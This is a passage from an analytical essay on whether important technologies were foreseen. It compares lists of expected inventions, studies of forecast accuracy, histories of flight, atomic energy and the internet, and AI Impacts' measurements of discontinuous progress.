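However, Clarke introduces the columns separately, as a list of what people had and had not anticipated, and the two tests can give different results. Archimedes could probably have understood Edison's first phonograph, in which a voice vibrates a needle that marks a sheet of foil, yet Clarke lists sound recording as unexpected. The telephone depends on electric currents, which Archimedes knew nothing about, but Clarke lists it as expected.

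The answer can also depend on how a device is built. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Charles Babbage worked out how a machine could perform any calculation as a series of small steps, but the engineers of his day could not make gears precise enough to finish it. Archimedes might have understood Babbage's machine if someone had shown it to him, but he would not have understood an electronic computer doing the same sums. In its strict form, Kelly's test therefore measures how strange a device's parts are, which is a poor guide to whether anyone had thought of it.

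Kelly then made his own list, covering the 45 years since Clarke's and a few inventions he thought Clarke had forgotten. He calls his choices subjective. He considers genetically modified crops expected because they are a kind of breeding. He also considers the World Wide Web expected because people had long wanted a universal library that could answer questions. He thinks the concepts behind DNA fingerprinting would mystify an ancient person, and he can't find a good analogy for virtual reality.

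This list is not based on a search of earlier writing either. A search would have cast doubt on including virtual reality, because Stanley Weinbaum's 1935 story "Pygmalion's Spectacles" described goggles that immersed the wearer in an artificial world.

From comparing the lists, Kelly hypothesizes that people expect an invention when they can picture it, usually through an analogy with a familiar activity or fantasy. Radar, atomic power and quantum computers are hard to picture in advance because they rely on forces that nobody can see. He predicts that the most unexpected inventions of the future will also rely on invisible forces, and that almost nothing a pill could do would surprise us, because everyone can imagine swallowing a pill.

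The hypothesis fits some of the listed inventions. Automobiles and aeroplanes, which have visible moving parts, are in Clarke's expected column, and radio, which uses invisible waves, is in the unexpected one. The telephone is a counterexample, because it is in the expected column even though its current is also invisible. Kelly could say that people pictured the telephone by analogy with shouting across a field, but the same analogy works for radio. He also derived the hypothesis from the lists it is meant to explain, so its fit with them is weak evidence. A better test would have one group of people rate how easy each invention is to picture, and another group search for early predictions of it without seeing those ratings.

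### A list chosen for impact

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up a list with a different purpose. In *Economic Transformations* (2005) they name 24 general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants more than ten thousand years ago. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads across much of the economy and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. To qualify for their list, a technology must meet these conditions:

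- It is recognisably the same technology throughout its life.
- It has much room for improvement at first.
- People eventually use it widely.
- It has many different uses.
- It has many spillovers, meaning effects on activities beyond the one that produced it.

The list includes the wheel, writing, iron, printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. It also includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. The conditions exclude many important inventions, such as the light bulb, which is in nearly every building but does little except give light.

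These conditions don't cover what people expected, so the list can't show whether important technologies tend to be surprises. But it does provide an independent judgement of impact to compare with Clarke's columns. It includes three of his expected entries (the steam engine, the automobile and the flying machine) and none of his unexpected entries by name.

Lipsey and his colleagues name broad technologies, while Clarke often names components and discoveries. The result of comparing their lists therefore depends heavily on whether the compiler lists the computer or the transistor inside it. Clarke's unexpected column includes transistors, on which the modern computer and the internet depend, so the comparison does not show that the most important technologies were all expected. It does suggest that a technology can transform the economy after people have imagined it for centuries.

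The impact of a general purpose technology is also a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed number of uses or spillovers that counts as "many". Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who made the term popular among economists in the 1990s, gave only the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as their leading examples. The list of 24 such technologies ends with nanotechnology, which the compilers expected to have its effect at some time in the twenty-first century. That entry is a forecast, so it rests on a different kind of evidence from the entry for the wheel.

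### Wild cards

Foresight practitioners, who help governments and companies prepare for possible futures, call an improbable event with very large consequences a wild card. John Petersen, an American futurist, popularized the term with *Out of the Blue* (1997), a catalogue of such events. He added that a wild card happens quickly, leaving institutions little time to adjust. He scored each event's impact using several factors, including how fast it would unfold and how far its effects would reach.

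The speed requirement makes the wild card category a poor fit for most of the seven test technologies. The automobile, for example, took decades to change where people lived and worked. A sudden laboratory breakthrough could count as a wild card even if its effects across society came slowly, but then the impact that qualifies it would come long after the event that surprised people.

Oliver Markley, another American futurist, argued in 2011 that practitioners should also consider credibility, by which he meant whether the relevant people believe that the event could happen. He distinguished four types, all with high impact:

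| Type | Likelihood | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High |
| II | High | Low |
| III | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High |

A large asteroid strike is an example of Type I, since most people accept that one could happen but it is very unlikely in any given year. Type II covers events that the best-informed people think likely and almost everyone else dismisses. Powered flight in 1902 fits if we judge its likelihood by the views of engineers who had read Chanute and its credibility by those of astronomers such as Newcomb. An event can move from Type II to Type III and then to Type IV as evidence builds and more people take it seriously. Markley thought forecasters could do the most good by finding Type II events early, while there was still time to prepare.

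This scheme improves on a single column headed "unexpected" because it separates an event's probability from what people believe about it. But someone has to estimate that probability, and the experts they consult may be wrong. A practitioner who asked eminent scientists about flight in 1902 would have heard that it was impossible and left it out. The scheme also has no place for events unknown to everyone, the first of Aven's three kinds.

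### Watching for disruption

In its 2010 report on disruptive technologies, the National Research Council tried to reduce this dependence on a few experts. Its committee defined a disruptive technology as an innovative one that triggers sudden and unexpected effects, so the term covers both expectation and impact. The committee also sorted technologies by how they cause disruption, such as by making other technologies possible, replacing an older product, or becoming powerful only in combination with something else.

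The committee proposed a "persistent" forecasting system that would run continuously, instead of a fixed list. It would collect ideas from people of many countries, ages and professions, because a panel of similar experts is likely to share blind spots. Analysts would then describe possible disruptions and identify the events that would have to precede each one, which the committee called signposts. They would track measures such as the price of a component for signals that a signpost was near.

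For a private satellite industry, for example, a signpost might be a reusable rocket, and analysts might track the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit. This approach suits technologies that become disruptive when their price or performance crosses a threshold. It is less suited to discoveries such as fission, where there was no falling price to watch. People would still use judgement to choose the signposts, but would record them in advance so that others could later check whether the system had worked. The report proposed such a system but did not test it, so there is no success rate to compare with the record of ordinary expert panels.

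### How the lists class the test set

Petersen, Markley and the 2010 committee considered future events, so the table below covers only the three lists of inventions. Kelly's column includes the one test technology whose placement he explains.

| Technology | Clarke | Kelly | Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | | | General-purpose |
| Telegraph | | | |
| Telephone | Expected | | |
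| Automobile | Expected | | General-purpose |
| Aeroplane | Expected | | General-purpose |
| Radio | Unexpected | | |
| Internet | | Expected (as the Web) | General-purpose |

Clarke names steam engines but not railways. A railway also needs iron rails, stations and a timetable, and Lipsey and his colleagues list it separately from the steam engine.

An important technology can be missing from the lists. The telegraph is missing from all three, yet Clarke wrote in his essay of about 1970 that the modern United States could not have existed without the railway and the telegraph. One reason the economists' list has no separate entries for the telegraph, the telephone and radio may be that it includes electricity, which powers them. They may also have too few separate uses to qualify, since all three mainly carry messages.

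The sharpest disagreement about expectation concerns the internet. Kelly considers the Web expected because people had long imagined a universal library. Taleb calls the internet's spread a black swan, but he is judging its arrival in ordinary life rather than the idea. Clarke's experience supports both views. He had forecast that people would call up newspapers and library books on a screen at home, but in 1999 he admitted he had never imagined that the personal computer would bring such services into every home.

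### Edgerton's objection

The historian David Edgerton objects to the kind of history on which such lists usually rest. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006) he argues that people tell the history of technology as a series of famous inventions, each dated to when it was new. Readers learn little from this about which technologies people used, in what numbers and for how long. The German army of the Second World War, remembered for its tanks and rockets, depended on enormous numbers of horses. At the end of the twentieth century the world's factories made far more bicycles than cars, although histories of transport usually treat the bicycle as something the car replaced. A history based on use would also give more space to things like corrugated iron, which housed many people in poor countries but seldom appears in lists of great inventions.

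A compiler who starts a list of surprises from famous inventions will miss technologies that spread unexpectedly without much publicity, and may credit an invention with effects that came much later, after other people had improved it and made it cheap. Edgerton argues that wide use does not prove a technology's importance, which also depends on the alternatives people had.

Clarke's defenders can answer that he was asking whether people had foreseen an invention, so the date it first appeared is the right one to use. How many people later owned a telephone has no bearing on whether anyone had imagined one in 1800. This is a good defence of the columns as a record of ideas, but it does not help a forecaster who takes the unexpected column as a list of things that changed the world, because Clarke did not choose his entries by their effects.

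Lipsey and his colleagues have a stronger reply, because they listed only technologies that came into wide use. Their list includes iron and the waterwheel, and it often dates a technology by when it became important. For example, they place printing in the sixteenth century, although Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s. But they judged how widely each technology was used without a common measure, so a critic could fairly argue that the bicycle belongs on the list. They could exclude it for having few uses or spillovers, but the critic could point to its effects on road surfaces, mass manufacturing and women's freedom to travel, and the criteria do not specify how many such effects are enough.

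## What people predicted at the time

A written prediction is the most direct evidence that someone expected a technology, because hindsight can't change what is already in print. But one prediction proves only that one person had the idea. To find out what engineers expected in 1900, a historian needs a fair sample of their predictions from that year, including the failed ones that nobody now quotes.

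Several researchers have collected samples of predictions and counted how many came true. These counts measure the forecasters' accuracy, not how many important technologies came as a surprise.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose that 50 important technologies appear over thirty years and two panels published forecasts for the period. Panel A made 100 careful predictions, mostly of small improvements to existing machines, while Panel B made 1,000 adventurous predictions.

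| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 100 | 1,000 |
| Predictions that came true | 80 | 60 |
| **Share of predictions that came true** | **80%** | **6%** |
| Important technologies that appeared | 50 | 50 |
| Important technologies the panel had predicted | 10 | 45 |
| **Share of important technologies predicted** | **20%** | **90%** |

Panel A is a much better forecaster than Panel B by the usual measure, yet it never mentioned 40 of the 50 technologies that mattered. Panel B mentioned nearly all of them, but it also listed 940 things that never happened, so it would be odd to say that it expected the ones that did. A mention is good evidence of expectation only if the forecaster thought the event likely, so stated probabilities are helpful. Recent surveys about AI collect them, but most older predictions don't include them.

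The published studies measure the share of predictions that came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared unpredicted. They consider this a more profound limitation than the difficulty of scoring vague statements, and say it is common in the technology forecasting literature. To fill this gap, researchers would have to choose the important technologies first, without knowing whether anyone had predicted them, and then search the earlier literature for predictions of them.

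### How often predictions came true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. This standard is lenient because an undated prediction can stay "in process" indefinitely.

General technical expertise was at best weakly related to the accuracy of predictions, and expertise in the particular field was not related to it at all. This weakens any argument that a technology was unforeseeable because a famous expert dismissed it. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. This gives some systematic support to Clarke's and Asimov's remarks about the automobile, although effects are also harder to score, because it is usually clear whether a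 machine exists but not whether it has made cities "better".

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list's accuracy. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the panel's eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard.

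Albright kept vague forecasts and let the panel interpret them. The panelists disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new form of exercise could satisfy. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement, because a forecast that half the panel rated 1 and half rated 3 passes just like one that everyone rated 2.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising steadily. One of the best-rated forecasts was cheap, high-capacity communication around the world. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

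Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They called a separate list of "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser converts this to probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent, so they presumably gave each item on the main list more than 83 per cent. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. We therefore can't tell which successful forecasts were bold and which would have seemed obvious to any engineer.

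### Method, horizon and the scoring rule

Two related projects counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. The allowed error, early or late, was 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of 300 technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. About 38 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those with longer horizons. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too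 late. The team also found that forecasts in government documents needed the most interpretation.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from spacecraft to population. Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and rejected eight because they were causal claims or relied on words such as "perhaps". For other loose terms, she used a standard lexicon so that her analysts would interpret them the same way. They could determine the outcome of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 per cent) had succeeded. For technology forecasts, the figure was 37 per cent.

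Even with the lexicon, 41 per cent of the verified forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation. One, from a 1964 RAND Corporation study, predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

Mullins found that 48 per cent of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of those based on expert opinion. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from that same RAND study, so the difference may reflect one poor document. Unlike Fye and colleagues, she found that success rates did not fall for more distant forecasts. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and ten-year forecasts 34 per cent. The scoring rule favours distant forecasts, since it gives a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year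 forecast only six years. But both projects used that rule, so it doesn't explain why they disagree. The choice of documents is a more likely reason, since the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins, selected hers partly for their analytical rigour.

Kott and Perconti reported much higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They left out statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and rewrote hedged forecasts as plain assertions. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies were more accurate. Those about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged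 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

Much of the gap between 76 per cent and 14 per cent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had demonstrated, sold or fielded it by 2020, so one that arrived fifteen years early still counted. Under the 30 per cent rule, it would usually have failed. Their score therefore mostly measures whether forecasters were right about what was possible, while Fye's measures whether they were right about timing. Neither measures how widely a technology was used. As Mullins explains, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not.

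The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's sample also contradict one another. One forecaster said there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while others said a laser on an aircraft would shoot down other aircraft. Somebody in the sample would have been right whatever happened. A historian who looks only for successful predictions will find one for almost any technology that people were arguing about.

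### The aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, whose dismissal of flight Clarke treated as a failure of nerve, argued from size in an article of October 1903. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the load. A small model might therefore fly even though a version large enough to carry a man could not. Newcomb also asked how a pilot would stop, since a machine that slowed down would lose its support and fall.

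The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. A designer also does not have to enlarge every part in proportion. Newcomb had written in 1901 that carrying even one man would require some new metal or new force. The Wright brothers flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower.

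There was already good evidence against Newcomb's argument. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. In 1898 the US War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man, which is stronger evidence that people expected manned flight than a written prediction would be. Langley's full-sized aeroplane fell into the Potomac about two weeks before Newcomb's article appeared, which may have made the argument seem more convincing than it was. The Wrights flew eight weeks after the article was published.

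The Wright brothers also had doubts. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves. The aeronautical literature that Clarke says contained the basic facts also contained serious errors. In 1908, Wilbur told a French audience that after the 1901 trials he had said to his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling this seven years later, and the story was better because they had flown only two years after the trials. A biography that Orville authorised in 1943 changed the fifty years to a thousand. It is safer to conclude that Wilbur was discouraged in 1901 than to rely on either number.

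In *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells predicted that an aeroplane would have flown and come home safely long before 2000, and "very probably before 1950". He also thought that flying would never seriously change transport.

Even people who were sure the aeroplane would come were surprised by when it came. Newcomb was surprised that it was possible, but Langley and his funders were not. The first machine's performance was unremarkable, since its longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, much less than Langley's model had flown. Wells, who had been right about almost everything else, was surprised by how the aeroplane was eventually used.

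### Atomic energy

Writers imagined atomic energy before physicists had evidence for it. The SF Encyclopedia describes Robert Cromie's 1895 novel *The Crack of Doom*, in which a mad scientist declares that one grain of matter contains enough energy to raise a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles. That would take about 3 trillion joules. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a grain of matter, about 0.065 grams, is equivalent to 5.8 trillion joules. Cromie's figure was within a factor of two of this, ten years before the equation existed. He could not have calculated it, so it was a lucky guess that gave his readers no good reason to expect atomic power.

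Ernest Rutherford had reasons for his scepticism. Speaking in September 1933, he described experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A single collision could release more energy than the proton had brought, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process consumed far more energy than it produced. He concluded that anyone who looked to it for power was talking "moonshine", and he was right about the method he described.

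In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and thought of a different method. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would cause two more, then four, then eight. After about eighty doublings, there would be as many reactions as atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

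Leo Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and at first suspected beryllium. The answer came only in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard had predicted what the missing process would do, but not that it would be fission. He had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes cities destroyed by atomic bombs, so he knew of the use before he saw how anyone might achieve it.

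Szilard's secret patent shows that published predictions can be an incomplete record of what people foresaw. Kott and Perconti argue that most forecasts made twenty or thirty years ahead appear in the open literature, even those on military subjects. But in 1936, a reader of the open literature would have found Rutherford's opinion and not Szilard's patent.

Before 1939, most physicists knew that atoms held energy but knew of no practical way to release it, so for them atomic energy was a surprise of possibility. After the discovery of fission, the remaining questions were about timing and engineering. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Robert Heinlein, Lester del Rey and Cleve Cartmill all published fairly accurate stories about atomic energy between 1940 and 1944. The bomb was also a surprise of performance because it was so much more powerful than earlier explosives, but people had imagined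 its use in war longer than any other aspect of it.

### The internet

People predicted many of the internet's uses before anyone had thought of linking computers. Wang's *Technological predictions* cites a 1940 forecast of video calling and a 1938 forecast that radio would deliver a newspaper each morning to a machine in the home. Radio experts said at the time that only certain technical details stood in the way. The function they predicted did arrive, but most people got it decades later than they expected.

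In the late 1930s Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia that would index all human knowledge. He expected students anywhere to use a projector and microfilm to examine an exact copy of any book or document in their own studies. He foresaw universal access to documents but not computers. His proposal also differed from a network on which anybody could publish, because he expected scholars to organise the material.

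The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came much closer. In 1963 he sent colleagues a memorandum about an "Intergalactic Computer Network", and he directed the Pentagon office that later funded ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), he and Robert Taylor predicted that people would form online communities based on common interests rather than location. They asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right, because a network open only to a favoured few would widen inequality. They also said, perhaps jokingly, that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be busy adapting software to new computers.

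The science fiction writer Murray Leinster had already imagined some of the harm in his story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946). In the story, families have machines at home that provide news, video calls and answers from a central store. One machine begins to answer every question, including questions about how to commit crimes. The story shows that a person in 1946 could imagine such a problem, but not that anyone expected it.

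Even people who knew the internet well could misjudge how it would be used. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for about twenty years, wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper.

The internet surprised people mainly through its uses and effects, which fits Wise's finding that people predict effects less well than devices. Licklider was not surprised that it was possible, and cheap communication was among Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts. But combining video calls from one prediction, electronic newspapers from another and online communities from a third exaggerates how much people foresaw. Few people in 1968 had put these ideas together, and fewer had predicted how widely the result would spread.

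### When several people invent the same thing

Historians can also look for signs that a technology was foreseeable even if nobody wrote a prediction. If several people independently make the same invention within a few years, the knowledge they needed must have been available, and a well-informed observer might have expected one of them to succeed.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas compiled 148 examples from histories of science and invention. They noted that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions become inevitable when their preconditions are in place, but thought, much as Popper did later, that people could not know in advance what those inventions would be.

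Another sociologist, Robert Merton, argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. One reason they occur is that researchers abandon a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it, which prevents many second discoveries.

Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discovery is inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not who worked on the same problem and failed. Two successes in three attempts would suggest that the discovery was nearly certain, while two in three hundred would not.

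A simple model shows how much this matters. According to Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, the psychologist Dean Simonton examined 1,546 cases and found that the number of independent discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Suppose that each possible discovery has one discoverer on average. The probability that exactly k people make it is then e^(−1)/k!, which gives:

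- nobody: 37 per cent
- one person: 37 per cent
- two or more people: 26 per cent

In this model, multiple discoveries are common, yet people miss more than a third of what is within reach. The model assumes that discoverers act independently. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) disputes this assumption and finds that the numbers follow a power law instead. The paper still supports Merton, because breakthroughs in its citation data usually come in multiples.

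Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count simultaneous inventions across whole fields, since lists of examples can't show how common they are. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved independent discovery. About 6.3 million American patent applications led to only 1,329 formal disputes over who had invented something first, or 0.02 per cent. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent.

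These figures seem to conflict with *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, in which Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more near-simultaneous inventors. Clancy answers that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important and uncommon for the rest. More researchers compete to develop the important ideas. Important inventions also attract more lawsuits and more historians, so rival inventors are more likely to be on record. Finding several inventors for one of the seven test technologies is therefore weak evidence that it was unusually foreseeable.

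### The telephone, and what counts as the same invention

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Hounshell (1981) calls this a classic example of simultaneous invention and says Gray's description arrived a few hours after Bell's. Kelly says Gray's came first, as does *Who Invented the Telephone?*, which adds that the two men had been in contact. If each knew roughly what the other was doing, their inventions were not fully independent. Still, both thought of sending speech by varying the resistance in an electric circuit, so at least a few specialists could see in 1876 that a telephone was possible.

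The telephone may have been almost inevitable as a device, but its value was not obvious, and what it became could surprise even its inventors. Kelly reports that Gray's patent attorney advised him to drop his claim to have been first because the telephone was not worth serious attention. Simultaneous invention is evidence about whether and when a device could be built, but it is weak evidence about how people would use it.

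There is also no agreed standard for calling two inventions the same. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who studied the scientists said to have discovered the conservation of energy in the 1840s and concluded that they had not really made the same discovery. He argued that each had found a part of what later became one principle, and that only people who knew the principle could see that the parts belonged together. The list of multiples therefore depends partly on hindsight.

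Atomic research during the Second World War provides an unusually good test, because secrecy kept the teams apart. Kelly describes a study in which the physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Once people knew about fission, the abstract formula seems to have been close to inevitable. But the teams emphasised different factors and made different assumptions. Four largely ignored the result as merely theoretical, and only two built it into their experiments.

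How foreseeable the electric light looks depends on how it is defined. Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. All 23 count if the invention is defined as "a lamp that glows when current passes through it". But they used different filaments, wires and strengths of current, so a definition that required Edison's design would exclude most or all of them. The broad definition makes the invention look foreseeable because it describes a function, and Gilfillan had already argued that forecasters can predict functions. It does not show that anyone could have foreseen which bulb would be cheap and durable enough to light a city.

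## Jumps in long-run performance records

Performance records can show how far a technology departed from past progress, even when nobody recorded a prediction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden jumps in dozens of these records, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Its researchers wanted to know how often such jumps happen, because people disagree about whether progress in AI will be gradual or sudden.

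### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

1. **Choose a metric.** The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, then looked for a relevant measure with historical data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton that one person could gin in a day.
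2. **Estimate the earlier rate of progress.** They judged whether the record so far looked linear, rising by the same amount each year, or exponential, rising by the same percentage. They then averaged the progress between the first and last points of the period that seemed relevant.
3. **Convert the new record into years.** They calculated how long the improvement would have taken at the earlier rate.
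4. **Subtract the time that passed** since the previous record.
5. **Judge whether the earlier trend was clear.** If it was clear enough for the jump to be remarkable, they called the jump a robust discontinuity.

For a linear trend, the third and fourth steps amount to this:

jump in years = (new record − previous record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the record had instead been growing exponentially, by a third of one per cent a year, the same machine would have produced a discontinuity of about 81 years.

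AI Impacts subtracts the time since the previous record when it measures a jump, so a record that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend does not count as a discontinuity. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

The last step relies on a researcher's judgement and removes most of the candidates. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years and judged only 20 of them robust. Columbus's second voyage to the Americas, in 1493, was much quicker than his first, and AI Impacts measures the improvement as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers attribute it to factors such as the crew's experience and ordinary variation between voyages, and it is not among their large robust jumps.

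### The findings of 2020

Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events each caused a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at previous rates in at least one record.

| Date | Event | Record | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
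| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
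| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the researchers' best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too thin or erratic for this to be clearly remarkable.

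AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) covers 38 trends, of which 12 (32 per cent) contained at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, but these jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Grace's post on the project gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

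The yearly rate depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a record covering a few decades counts as much as one covering several thousand years. It also gives a rate of only about 0.02 per cent for all the years together, but warns that long early periods with poor data strongly affect this figure.

The researchers picked cases because they looked discontinuous. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. The 32 per cent is therefore at best a loose upper limit on how many ordinary trends contain a large jump. Estimating a base rate for technologies in general would require a sample chosen differently, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere later attempted.

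Much of the data came from Wikipedia and other online sources that the team had not thoroughly checked. Grace expected further work to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### Cables under the Atlantic

Four of the ten large jumps occurred in records for crossing the Atlantic. Until 1858 the quickest way to get a message from New York to London was by ship, which took about nine days at the record speed of 14 knots. In August of that year, engineers sent the first messages through a telegraph cable on the ocean floor.

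The 1858 transatlantic cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and it failed within six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years for a 140-character message, a length the researchers admit was somewhat arbitrary. Grace estimates that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. If the researchers had measured how quickly a whole newspaper's text could cross the ocean, they would have found no jump in 1858.

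The next working cable, in 1866, produced a jump of another 1,335 years. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support after the failure of 1858. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money for them. She thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. If so, the timing of the jump depended partly on his persistence, although any working cable would have been far faster than a ship.

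Calling the 1866 jump robust is open to question. Grace did not count the pyramid of Meidum, which came soon after Djoser's and was also much taller than the earlier trend implied, because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser. The same doubt could apply to the 1866 cable, which came only eight years after another enormous jump.

AI Impacts expected jumps to be more likely in a record limited to the ocean, because such a record excludes anything that works only on land. Telegraph lines and chains of semaphore towers had already carried messages overland. To someone who followed the telegraph on land, the 1858 transatlantic cable extended an existing technology to a harder route.

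### The flight of 1919

Steamships had been getting faster across the Atlantic for about eighty years before an aeroplane beat them. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, a crossing took more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service, so the records for this period are unusually complete. By 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots.

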